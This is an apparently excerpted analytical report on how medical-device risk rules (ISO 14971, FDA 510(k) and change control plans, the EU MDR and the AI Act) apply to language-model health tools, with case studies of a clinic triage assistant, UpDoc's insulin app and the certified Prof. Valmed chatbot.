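
Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a month and 2% of them describe emergencies, which makes 200. The model labels 10% of those too low, roughly GPT-5.5's better result, so 20 patients get the wrong advice. Half of them follow it and delay getting care. One in ten of those who delay comes to harm that prompt care would have prevented. The estimate is then one harmed patient a month:

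10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1

If the hazardous situation is that a patient with an emergency delays care because of the label, P1 is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 1 in 1,000 messages. P2 is 1 in 10, so the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 messages.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their assumed values. The lower and higher values are illustrative, although some come from the studies above.

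| Input | Assumed value | Harmed per month at a lower value | Harmed per month at a higher value | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that are emergencies | 2% | 0.25 (at 0.5%) | 2.2 (at 4.4%) | Roughly, for people seeking advice online |
| Emergencies labelled too low | 10% | 0.2 (at 2%) | 5 (at 50%) | Yes, but mostly on written test cases |
| Patients who follow the wrong advice | 50% | 0.5 (at 25%) | 1.8 (at 90%) | No |
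| Patients harmed by the delay | 10% | 0.1 (at 1%) | 3 (at 30%) | No, except for delays in particular diseases |

The assistant would harm one patient in about 33 years if all four inputs were at their lower values, and about 59 patients a month if all four were at their higher values. A manufacturer could therefore justify almost any conclusion by choosing values from these ranges.

The closest evidence on whether people follow advice to stay at home is about advice to seek emergency care. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a study in which 53% of patients triaged as emergencies by a tool did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Advice to stay at home is easier to follow, so the share who follow it may be higher. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka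 and colleagues, 2026) compares a questionnaire with a chat interface partly by the care users intend to seek, but users may not act on those intentions.

The review also found no reports of serious adverse events attributable to AI triage, but this is limited evidence of safety. One of its studies covered 877 assessments, and at a rate of 1 harm in 10,000 messages, the expected number of harms in a study of that size is about 0.09.

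Multiplying averages also assumes that the inputs are unrelated, which is doubtful. A patient who writes that she probably just pulled a muscle may be more likely to get a self-care label and more willing to believe it. In the ChatGPT Health study, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases when someone else's mistaken opinion was added, compared with 3.3% without it. If the patients the model misjudges are also the most inclined to follow its advice, the true risk is higher than the estimate.

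Some of these patients would have waited until Monday even without the assistant. The manufacturer can raise this when it weighs benefits against residual risk, but it needs evidence of what the clinic's patients did before the assistant was introduced. The clinic could also check how many people with a self-care label went to hospital within a week. That would help replace the two unmeasured inputs with data, although it would miss patients who went to a hospital that doesn't share its records.

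### How many tests are enough

Testing can narrow the estimate of the under-triage rate, but it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

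To show that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians in a recent clinical study never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3% with a sample of 98. The patients already had appointments, so the result provides little evidence about people who message a clinic in an emergency.

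Suppose the messaging assistant's manufacturer wants to reduce the estimated harm from one patient a month to one in about eight years. If the other inputs stay the same, the under-triage rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.1%. To show this, the manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 emergency messages without a miss. The clinic receives only 200 a month, so collecting that many would take 15 months. The manufacturer could write test messages much faster, but it would then have to show that they resemble what patients send.

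The rule also requires the tests to be independent. If the 128 correct responses on textbook emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study were independent, they would put the failure rate below about 2.3%. But they cover only four conditions, with small variations, and a perfect record on four independent cases would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The upper limit supported by the study lies somewhere between these figures.

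Someone also has to decide which label is right. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to reconsider 15 contested answers, the doctor's choice fell within the test's accepted range for only six. If doctors disagree about one message in a hundred, no number of tests can show that the model is wrong less than once in 10,000. The manufacturer can avoid part of this problem by counting only clear emergencies, but the danger is often in the unclear ones.

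Strictly speaking, the count of successful tests returns to zero when the supplier changes the model. The manufacturer can still reuse the labelled messages and compare the new version's results with the old ones case by case, but versions with similar overall scores may differ in their rare failures. Collecting 3,000 real emergencies would take 15 months, while OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o versions.

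### Controls and the limits of warnings

The fixed questions and coded rule that guard against changes in the model also lower the risk estimate. If they catch half of the emergencies that the model misses, the estimate falls from one harmed patient a month to one every two months.

Removing the self-care label would be a stronger design, but the model could still label an emergency as needing only an appointment, which is close to the mistake ChatGPT Health made with asthma. The model would also offer appointments to everyone with a cold, leaving fewer for people who are seriously ill.

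ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to consider risks that its risk controls create, including too much caution. In *CARE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 with the short instruction recommended urgent care for 16.5% of the messages that did not need it. At that rate, the assistant would send about 1,600 patients a month to the emergency department unnecessarily, while correctly labeling 180 real emergencies. The real number of unnecessary visits should be lower because the benchmark contains few of the simple requests a clinic gets and its urgent category includes same-day care. Even a fraction of 1,600 could overwhelm a small hospital or teach patients to ignore the label.

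Warnings are much cheaper, so manufacturers may be tempted to rely on them. The guidance to ISO 14971 distinguishes information for safety, which tells users how to avoid harm, from disclosure of residual risk, which tells them that some risk remains. "AI can make mistakes" is a disclosure. It doesn't help the woman with the sore calf avoid harm, because she can't tell that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

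"Call an ambulance if you become short of breath" is information for safety. It could save her life, but only after the clot has started to cause new symptoms, and only if she reads the warning and recognises them. Long lists of warnings make this harder. Hua and colleagues describe a user who writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT's answer advises sitting down and eating something, lists more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and asks its own questions only at the end. Each part is medically relevant, but a dizzy person could easily miss what to do next.

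Researchers are still studying whether better warnings help. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read prepared health conversations and rated their trust in the model and their confidence in deciding whether to rely on it. Such ratings can help a manufacturer choose between wordings, but they don't show how many patients would go to hospital. Without a test of what people do, the manufacturer should assume that a warning reduces the risk very little. If a warning persuaded one in ten patients who would otherwise have stayed at home to go to hospital, the assistant would still harm 0.9 patients a month.

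### Listing hazards when patients can write anything

A more basic objection is that nobody can list everything a patient might write to a chatbot or every way a model might answer. The ISO 14971 method begins with a list of hazards and the events that lead from them to harm, so a manufacturer could not truthfully claim that its risk file was complete, however carefully it calculated each entry.

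Manufacturers can reply that a risk file doesn't need an entry for every message, because it can group messages by the harm that could result. For the assistant, the main groups would be delayed treatment of an emergency, an unnecessary trip to hospital, injury from the advice itself, failure to help someone at risk of suicide, and no answer because the model is unavailable. Thousands of messages can lead to the same delayed treatment, and one nurse or one rule may protect against many of them. The manufacturer can estimate how often each group occurs from a sample of messages, without knowing every cause in advance.

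This reply works well for choosing controls but less well for predicting failures. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a crisis message to people with suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it showed the message in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. A risk file could easily have listed suicide as a harm and the crisis message as its control, but few people would have thought to test whether normal blood results stopped the message from appearing.

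Grouping risks by harm is a reasonable way to organise the risk management file, provided the manufacturer treats the list of causes as unfinished. The manufacturer should test each control with irrelevant details added, such as laboratory results or a relative's opinion, and regularly review a sample of real conversations after release. A sample drawn only from complaints would miss patients who never learned that the advice was wrong.

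### Guidance for machine learning

Two documents explain how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published AAMI TIR34971 in 2023. It gives examples of hazards from data, bias and users' excessive trust in a system. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) says that for three years TIR34971 was the closest thing the field had to consensus guidance.

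Its international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out on 17 June 2026. It builds on the AAMI report and goes through the ISO 14971 process clause by clause, without adding requirements. The final draft from ISO (2026) has annexes on bias, examples of hazards, questions for identifying hazards, and devices with some autonomy. It also advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the device at the start of development, so that test results can't influence them.

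The new document does not cover the messaging assistant, because its scope, as ISO states it, excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A wrapper's manufacturer can still use parts of it, such as its examples of bias and excessive trust, which are relevant to any chatbot. But much of its advice concerns choosing training data and training a model, which the model's supplier has already done. The draft also suggests that the people managing the risks should know about the training data, but a wrapper's manufacturer usually can't get that information.

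ISO 14971 itself still applies to the assistant, because it covers medical devices whatever technology they use.

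## UpDoc, an insulin app cleared with a language model at its front end

A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty of estimating a language model's errors by leaving the medical decision to ordinary code. UpDoc, a California company founded by two Stanford physicians, appears to have done this in an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. The company says patients talk to a large language model, but FDA's published documents on the clearance do not mention one.

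### How the app adjusts a dose

Too little insulin leaves a patient's blood glucose high, and too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, unconsciousness or death. Clinicians therefore often start with a cautious dose and adjust it in steps, a process called titration. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, says a patient may wait three months for the appointment where a doctor makes the next adjustment. UpDoc makes these adjustments between appointments.

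FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients, and a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The clinician prescribes the app and uses the portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them, the glucose target, and what to do about low or high readings. The patient reports glucose values, meals, symptoms and insulin taken by typing, chatting or speaking. A connected glucose meter or continuous monitor can also send readings directly.

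The cloud application computes the next dose from the clinician's settings, but FDA does not specify which of the two services does this. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers, partly from UpDoc's patents, that a language model turns the conversation into structured data, such as a number and a time, and that conventional code then applies the clinician's rules. Patents don't show how the cleared product works, but FDA requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic when UpDoc changes the product, which supports this inference.

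### Clearance by comparison with d-Nav

A 510(k) device can use different technology from its predicate if the intended use is the same and the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin dosing system. Both products need a prescription, and both calculate the next insulin dose from a patient's glucose readings.

FDA classes both as drug dose calculators, under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". According to Innolitics, this regulation covers calculators that use empirical equations and lacks the detailed list of special controls that many newer regulations have. It therefore sets no requirements for a conversational interface.

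The summary that UpDoc wrote for its submission, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, compares the two devices in detail:

| Feature | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad, chat, voice or connected device | Keypad or connected meter |
| Symptoms | Patients report them, and some lock the app | Not among the inputs |
| Largest change in dose | 20% by default, but the clinician can set another limit | 20%, or under 30% for increases in some plans |
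| Dose increases | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides | Weekly at most |
| Dose decreases | Daily, with clinician review if they repeat | Daily |

UpDoc calls voice and chat entry a key difference from d-Nav. The table of differences in FDA's decision summary covers only the insulin products each device supports, and FDA doesn't explain there why a conversational interface raises no different questions. One possible reason is that d-Nav's users could also enter a wrong number by mistyping it. But a language model, unlike a keypad, can record the wrong number even when the patient has reported the right one.

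### The evidence FDA lists

FDA reached its decision in 85 days. FDA lists three kinds of evidence: software documentation, including testing under IEC 62304; cybersecurity; and human factors studies, which test whether intended users can operate a product safely. The software file met FDA's expectations for a "major level of concern", the highest level in a scheme FDA had replaced in 2023.

The human factors studies included clinicians, as well as patients with varying experience with technology and with managing diabetes. FDA concluded that users could operate the device without errors that might compromise safety or treatment. It did not publish the number of participants, the tasks they performed, or how many used the voice interface.

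UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission. That is defensible for the dose calculation, because d-Nav already did a similar calculation and engineers can check a formula without testing it on patients. For the conversational part, the most useful evidence would be how often the app records a different value from the one the patient said, across accents, background noise and ways of phrasing a number. UpDoc may have given FDA such results, but neither has published any.

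UpDoc's history includes a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin app. Stanford Medicine (2024) reports that patients who used the app reached optimal glucose levels far faster than a control group. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that 81% of them had their glucose under control after two months, compared with about 25% of those receiving standard care. He also said that the trial tested a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". Patients in the voice group had five times as many prescription adjustments, which probably explains much of the benefit. The trial is good evidence for adjusting insulin more often, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the current product records speech.

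### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

UpDoc did not publicise the clearance until 25 June 2026, when it described the product as the first cleared software as a medical device to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). In September, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The same article quotes Vakili on FDA's policy but does not discuss his company's clearance.

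Innolitics raised the possibility in June that the announcement concerned a newer clearance that FDA had not yet published. This now seems unlikely. The law firm McGuireWoods, in McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, links the announcement to the December clearance. So does UpDoc's investor Oxeon, which describes the cleared insulin device as the one with the language model in Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*

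The two accounts could both be true if FDA defines generative AI devices narrowly. In its 2024 briefing paper, FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If UpDoc's model only collects data for a formula, FDA might not count the device as generative. FDA has not offered this explanation, and it doesn't fully fit the device. According to UpDoc's summary, patients can also receive their new treatment instructions by talking to the agent, so the agent helps deliver the output as well as collect the input.

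Alternatively, UpDoc may have added the language model after FDA's review, or the spokesperson may have been mistaken. FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices can't resolve this, because FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, warns that it is not comprehensive, and has said only that it will explore ways to tag devices containing foundation models. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency still plans to develop a policy on generative AI in devices. Neither FDA nor UpDoc appears to have explained the discrepancy since.

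The clearance is therefore firm evidence that FDA will accept an insulin calculator with a voice and chat interface, but weaker evidence that FDA's reviewers knowingly assessed a language model. FDA's documents name no model, supplier or version, so the public can't tell whether UpDoc is a wrapper in the strict sense. It may be, since Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that improving "frontier models" help systems like his.

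### The change control plan

FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for UpDoc, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's December 2024 final guidance on PCCPs for AI-enabled software recommends that a plan list the changes and their tests, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes.

In the decision summary, FDA announces six categories of change but lists only five, and UpDoc's summary also has five:

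1. Default settings and clinical definitions, such as the number of glucose readings in an average or the highest dose a clinician can configure.
2. Insulin products, such as newly approved formulations.
3. Dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and sliding scales.
4. The interface, including Spanish or Mandarin versions.
5. Methods of data entry, such as a new connection to a glucose monitor or additional voice commands.

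For every category, the updated software must pass all of its automated tests. The insulin dosing logic must remain deterministic, and the core clinical decision-making must not change. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Experts must also review the clinical and technical effects, and UpDoc must tell users what has changed.

Replacing the language model is not on the list, and under the published wording it probably falls outside the plan. The fifth category comes closest because the model is part of how patients enter data, but FDA's examples are new channels for data, not new software for interpreting an existing channel. UpDoc also limits this category to changes that leave data quality the same, and it would have to demonstrate that a new model does so.

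Changing the language model would not automatically require a new 510(k). Under FDA's ordinary rule, UpDoc would need one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company could argue that the dosing code is untouched and that its tests show the new model records values at least as well as the old one. But a model that records the wrong glucose value can change the dose even if the code is the same, so the case for a new 510(k) is stronger before those tests than after them. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA has asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models. UpDoc would also have the lifecycle duties that IEC 62304 imposes for any bought-in component.

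A future PCCP could cover a change of model, but requiring a 100% pass rate would be as unsuitable for the model as it is for the messaging assistant. Suppose UpDoc tested a new model on 500 spoken glucose reports. A model that recorded 99.9% of reports correctly would pass only about 61% of the time, and one that recorded 99% correctly would almost never pass. By the rule of three, even a perfect result would show only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. At that rate, a patient who reports one reading a day would still have about two wrong values recorded a year. The plan would therefore need to state an acceptable error rate and forbid the company from repeating the test until the model passed by chance.

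### One misheard glucose reading

Suppose a patient currently takes 10 units of insulin at breakfast, and her plan uses her glucose before lunch to adjust that dose. The target is 80 to 130 mg/dL, and the code averages her last three readings. The first two were 120 and 125. On the third day she tells the app, "Checked it at one, sixty-five." Her glucose is 65, which is low, but the conversational layer joins the time to the value and records 165.

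The true average is 103, within the target. With 165 recorded instead of 65, the code computes an average of 137 and correctly applies its rule for a high average by raising the dose, perhaps to 11 units. More urgently, she needs sugar now. A recorded value of 65 could have triggered an instruction to eat something sweet, but 165 does not.

Several checks could catch this error or reduce its effects. Some appear in FDA's documents, while others are part of Innolitics' reconstruction of the design.

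| Check | Where it comes from | Effect on this error |
|---|---|---|
| App repeats the value and asks for confirmation | Innolitics' reconstruction | Catches it if the patient notices |
| Code rejects impossible values | Innolitics' reconstruction | Misses it, because 165 is plausible |
| Meter sends the reading directly | FDA's documents | Prevents it, if she uses a connected meter |
| Certain symptoms change the dose or lock the app | FDA's documents | May catch it if she reports feeling shaky |
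| Default 20% limit on dose changes | FDA's documents | Limits the increase to 2 units |
| Patient and clinician can see the glucose log | FDA's documents | Shows 165, which looks ordinary |
| Clinician reviews repeated dose decreases | FDA's documents | Does not apply, because the dose went up |

The connected meter is the most reliable of these because it bypasses the conversation. Confirmation is cheaper but depends on the patient's attention, and low glucose can cause confusion, so she may be least able to spot the mistake when it matters most. The symptom lock also depends on what the patient notices, and some people feel nothing when their glucose is low. If she reports a symptom by voice, the same conversational layer has to record it correctly.

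The dose limit reduces the harm from one bad adjustment but doesn't address the missing advice to eat. It also applies to each change separately, so three wrong increases of 20% would raise the dose by 73% unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians are still double-checking the system. To find this error, they would need a recording or transcript of what the patient said, and FDA's documents don't mention either.

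The conversational layer could also misstate a dose to the patient after the code had computed it correctly. Ordinary code can prevent this by putting the number into a fixed sentence, but FDA's documents don't describe how the agent words its replies. The app does display the patient's current insulin instructions, so she could compare the agent's reply with them.

Innolitics concludes that the main risk in such a design is the model extracting the wrong facts rather than inventing a dose. This helps the manufacturer because extraction is easier to test. A tester can compare a recorded value with what the patient said, without needing several doctors to judge what the right advice would have been.

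### Other products that could use this design

The design suits tasks where a clinician can write the rules in advance and the rules need only a few inputs. Innolitics suggests other dose calculators, titration under a fixed protocol, and reminders to follow a care plan. An app that adjusts blood pressure drugs might work the same way, using home readings and a short list of side effects.

The clinic's messaging assistant could use part of the design. Patients could answer its fixed safety questions in their own words, and the model would turn each reply into a yes or no for the coded rules. The manufacturer would still have to show that the rules were safe, and the rules would protect patients only from the problems they covered.

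UpDoc's design would not suit open-ended diagnosis. The app doesn't interpret symptoms, and if a patient reports one that the treatment plan doesn't cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. That is sensible in an insulin app, where most reports should concern glucose and doses, but an app that invited people to describe any symptom would lock constantly under the same rule. To be useful, it would need either rules for much of medicine or to use the model to assess symptoms. If it used the model, its maker could no longer rely on a comparison with a dose calculator, and Innolitics expects that such a product might need more clinical evidence or a De Novo request.

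Companies have an incentive to move in that direction. In *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the law firm Steptoe predicts that they will give the model a little more of the decision with each new product. UpDoc's June announcement already markets a platform that goes beyond insulin instructions to trigger follow-up tests and coordinate care. The December clearance does not cover those additional functions, though some of them may not be device functions at all. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. If that system makes treatment decisions outside a plan that a clinician has set, UpDoc will need a new authorisation.

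## Prof. Valmed, a language model assistant certified under European device law

Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for clinicians from a German company of the same name, accepts questions from any area of medicine and uses a language model to write the answers. UpDoc's app, by contrast, locks when a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover. In April 2025, Prof. Valmed's partners announced that a notified body had certified the chatbot in class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four device classes. Five months earlier, Freyer and colleagues had found no approved device among 16 health applications built on language models.

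### What the company has made public

The German technology association VDE announced the certification in *Medical co-pilot* (2025). VDE is not an independent source, because its consultants helped the company create its quality system and technical documentation, and a testing centre that VDE had founded with the state of Hesse developed the software. VDE (2024) reported in March 2024 that the centre was already validating the product for approval, so the process took more than a year.

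iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a competitor's blog post, summarises the product's instructions for use. The software answers written questions with recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease. Users must have medical training, and they must not base a decision on its answers alone. The company also warns them that the answers draw on a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations may differ between countries.

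Prof. Valmed searches a library of more than 2.5 million curated documents and cites its sources. The company has not disclosed which model writes the answers. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of the product, cites a report that Prof. Valmed uses a GPT-4 model, which would make it a wrapper around a general-purpose model.

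They also found that the methods and results of the tests behind the certificate were not public. European law allows this, because it requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. VDE's announcement doesn't name the notified body either, although the CE mark on a class IIb device must carry that body's four-digit number. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the product passed, but they can't find out what error rate the notified body accepted.

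### How Rule 11 classifies software

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) determines the class of most medical software (quoted in a presentation by the German industry association BVMed, 2026). The class depends mainly on how seriously decisions based on the software's information could harm a patient.

| Class | Software that belongs in it | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Yes |
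| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or monitors vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | Yes |
| IIa | Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors other body processes | Yes |
| I | All other medical software | Usually no |

Decision support almost always informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so it is in class IIa or higher and a notified body must assess it. Few kinds of software fall into class I. In June 2025, EU authorities added a new class I example to their guidance, an app that turns selected symbols into speech, for instance for people with cerebral palsy. OpenRegulatory doubted that the app was a medical device at all.

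Read literally, Rule 11 might put Prof. Valmed in class III. A doctor can ask it whether to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, and a wrong decision could kill. The same EU guidance softens the rule by matching EU classes to the international forum's categories for software:

| Patient's condition | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
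|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Prof. Valmed covers all specialties, so its stated purpose includes critical conditions. Its recommendations guide the next test or treatment, but a clinician has to make the decision. Under the guidance, that corresponds to class IIb, which is the class Prof. Valmed received. The company's reasoning isn't public. It might have sought the less strict class IIa by claiming that the software only informs.

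In the United States, a similar tool might be exempt from FDA review as decision support software. Prof. Valmed accepts only text, uses published medical sources and shows references, so there would be a reasonable case for exempting it, at least for questions that aren't urgent. Telling clinicians not to rely on the answer alone can help take a product out of US device regulation, while in Europe it can at most lower the product's risk class.

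Europe also excludes some software from device law, though more narrowly. Under the EU guidance, software is not a device if it only provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways that are not directed at individual patients. A literature chatbot could try to claim this exclusion. According to iatroX, Prof. Valmed's terms of use state that it does not generate patient-specific recommendations. That would bring it close to the exclusion if it had not already sought certification.

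The company now describes a product that clearly analyses individual patients' data. In T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026), the company's chief executive, Vera Roedel, says it "incorporates medical history, patient records, and clinical context into every analysis". The software can run inside a doctor's practice system and use the patient's age, sex and history. T-Systems calls the product certified but doesn't explain whether the notified body assessed its use of patient records. Records can contain old diagnoses, copied errors and irrelevant results, so tests on short typed questions would not show how well the software handles them.

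### What a notified body examines

For a class IIb device, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and assesses the device's technical documentation. The documentation covers the intended purpose, the design, the risk analysis, the software tests and a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer argues that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The notified body repeats the audit at least once a year, and a certificate lasts at most five years.

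The notified body mostly reviews evidence that the manufacturer has produced. It can ask for more tests, but the MDR sets no minimum accuracy for a medical chatbot and requires no comparison with other chatbots. As under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but it must also persuade the notified body's reviewers that those criteria are good enough. As far as is publicly known, OpenEvidence has never had to persuade an outside reviewer of this.

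### What a closed collection solves

Retrieval gives the manufacturer a defined set of sources to control. The manufacturer can choose which guidelines enter the collection, record the version of each, remove those that a medical society withdraws, and make the software refuse to answer when a search finds nothing relevant. It can therefore list every source the answers are supposed to rely on, even though it can't list everything a clinician might ask. However, retrieval does not erase what the language model learned in training.

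In June 2025, Kirschner and colleagues asked Prof. Valmed 130 neurology questions, four times each. They drew the questions from American Academy of Neurology guidelines, and half described a patient. Based on the most common rating for each question, Prof. Valmed was correct on 99 (76.2%), inaccurate on 19 and wrong on nine, and it refused to answer three. "Wrong" included answers that were very incomplete or potentially dangerous. The rating changed between repetitions on 17 questions, so the certified product has the same variability that complicates testing under IEC 62304.

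The researchers had earlier results for 16 other models or configurations on the same questions. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, none of which used retrieval from selected sources. It did significantly worse than one, a reasoning model from Perplexity that could search only two neurology websites. These results are decent evidence that retrieval helps, but no evidence that certified products are more accurate than others. The comparison with Perplexity's model was a little unfair to Prof. Valmed, because the two websites belong to the academy that wrote the guidelines. But the questions had been public before the test, so Prof. Valmed's model may have seen them in training.

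A closed collection leaves at least three kinds of error.

The search returns five documents from a library of 2.5 million, and it can select the wrong ones. In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Prof. Valmed often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, many of them drug information sheets. Many of the diseases in the test were rare, and the researchers suggest that relevant documents may be scarce or worded differently from the question.

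The model can also cite real, relevant documents but combine them incorrectly. For example, it might take a dose from one guideline and overlook a second passage that halves the dose for patients with kidney disease. In the neurology test, answers that cited one of the academy's guidelines were more often correct, but the study was small and the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.65, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 4.12).

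Finally, clinicians will ask questions that the collection doesn't cover or that the software fails to recognise. Prof. Valmed's three refusals in neurology all concerned the diagnosis of brain death. Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Education Research*, found more refusals with 53 multiple-choice questions from a postgraduate course on multiple sclerosis:

| System | Correct, of questions answered | Correct, of all 53 |
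|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval from course materials | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Prof. Valmed | 91.3% | 79.2% |

Prof. Valmed left seven questions unanswered, and these appear as failures in the last column. That is somewhat harsh, since the researchers withheld two questions that needed an image, and these may be among the seven. None of the accuracy differences the researchers tested was statistically significant. The study may also overstate the benefit of retrieval for GPT-4o, because some of the teachers who wrote the course materials also wrote the questions. The company behind Prof. Valmed nevertheless promotes the study under a headline saying that the product "sets the benchmark in medical education".

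For a doctor, a refusal is usually better than a wrong answer, because the doctor can recognize it and look elsewhere. When Inojosa and colleagues asked 21 of the questions in open form, Prof. Valmed gave no clearly wrong answers, while GPT-4o gave them 14.3% of the time. But Prof. Valmed responded to some questions about multiple sclerosis by telling the user to ask something medical.

### Notified bodies on generative models and later changes

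Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, does not appear to have published a position on generative models. BioWorld (2025) reports that, in an April 2025 paper on the EU's AI Act, Team-NB asked for a "well-coordinated approach" among the member states that supervise notified bodies. The request is sensible, because individual auditors have given OpenRegulatory different answers to its questions about hosted models.

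The certificate shows that at least one notified body considers the existing rules adequate for a generative device. Ulrich Gassner, a specialist in medical device law, congratulated the company under a post by the AI Quality & Testing Hub, the centre that developed the software. He wrote that a notified body's willingness to certify such a product so soon "was not necessarily to be expected". It is hard to generalise from one case, particularly without knowing what persuaded the reviewers.

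Under the MDR, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any substantial changes it plans to make to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The notified body then decides whether the changes need further assessment. Adding a guideline to the library would probably be routine if the company had described the procedure in its file. Replacing the language model is harder to call routine, because the model interprets every question and writes every answer.

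Kirschner and colleagues worry that certified products will therefore fall behind, since their makers can't adopt new models as quickly as competitors can. That is a real disadvantage, but newer models are not always better at a given task. In the rheumatology study, ChatGPT-5 Thinking put the correct diagnosis first in 26.7% of cases, while the older GPT-4o had done so in 40.0% of the same cases in an earlier test. A company that had switched automatically could have made its product worse. If Prof. Valmed still uses a GPT-4o model through OpenAI's developer service, it will have to switch anyway by January 2027, when that model shuts down.

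The AI Act contains something similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. An expert quoted by VDE (2025) explains that manufacturers will be able to modify products already on the market within narrow limits if the notified body has approved the changes in advance. His example is a manufacturer retraining an algorithm for images or heart traces on local data. Replacing one company's language model with another's would be a much larger change.

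### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to medical devices in addition to the MDR. Under guidance from the MDCG (2025), the group of national device authorities, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Rule 11 requires this assessment for nearly all decision support, so nearly all AI decision support, including class IIa products, is also high-risk under the AI Act.

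Manufacturers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data governance and technical documentation, which Taylor Wessing's *A European Perspective #1* (2026) advises them to prepare for alongside their MDR work. They must also keep logs, provide for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Much of this overlaps with what device manufacturers already do. Data governance is the hardest part for an application built on another company's model, because the AI Act's requirements cover the origin and quality of training data that the other company chose.

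These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). High-risk systems in areas the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, now have until December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and took effect in August 2026. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), criticises the amendment as mostly cosmetic because it delays the demands on high-risk systems without reducing them.

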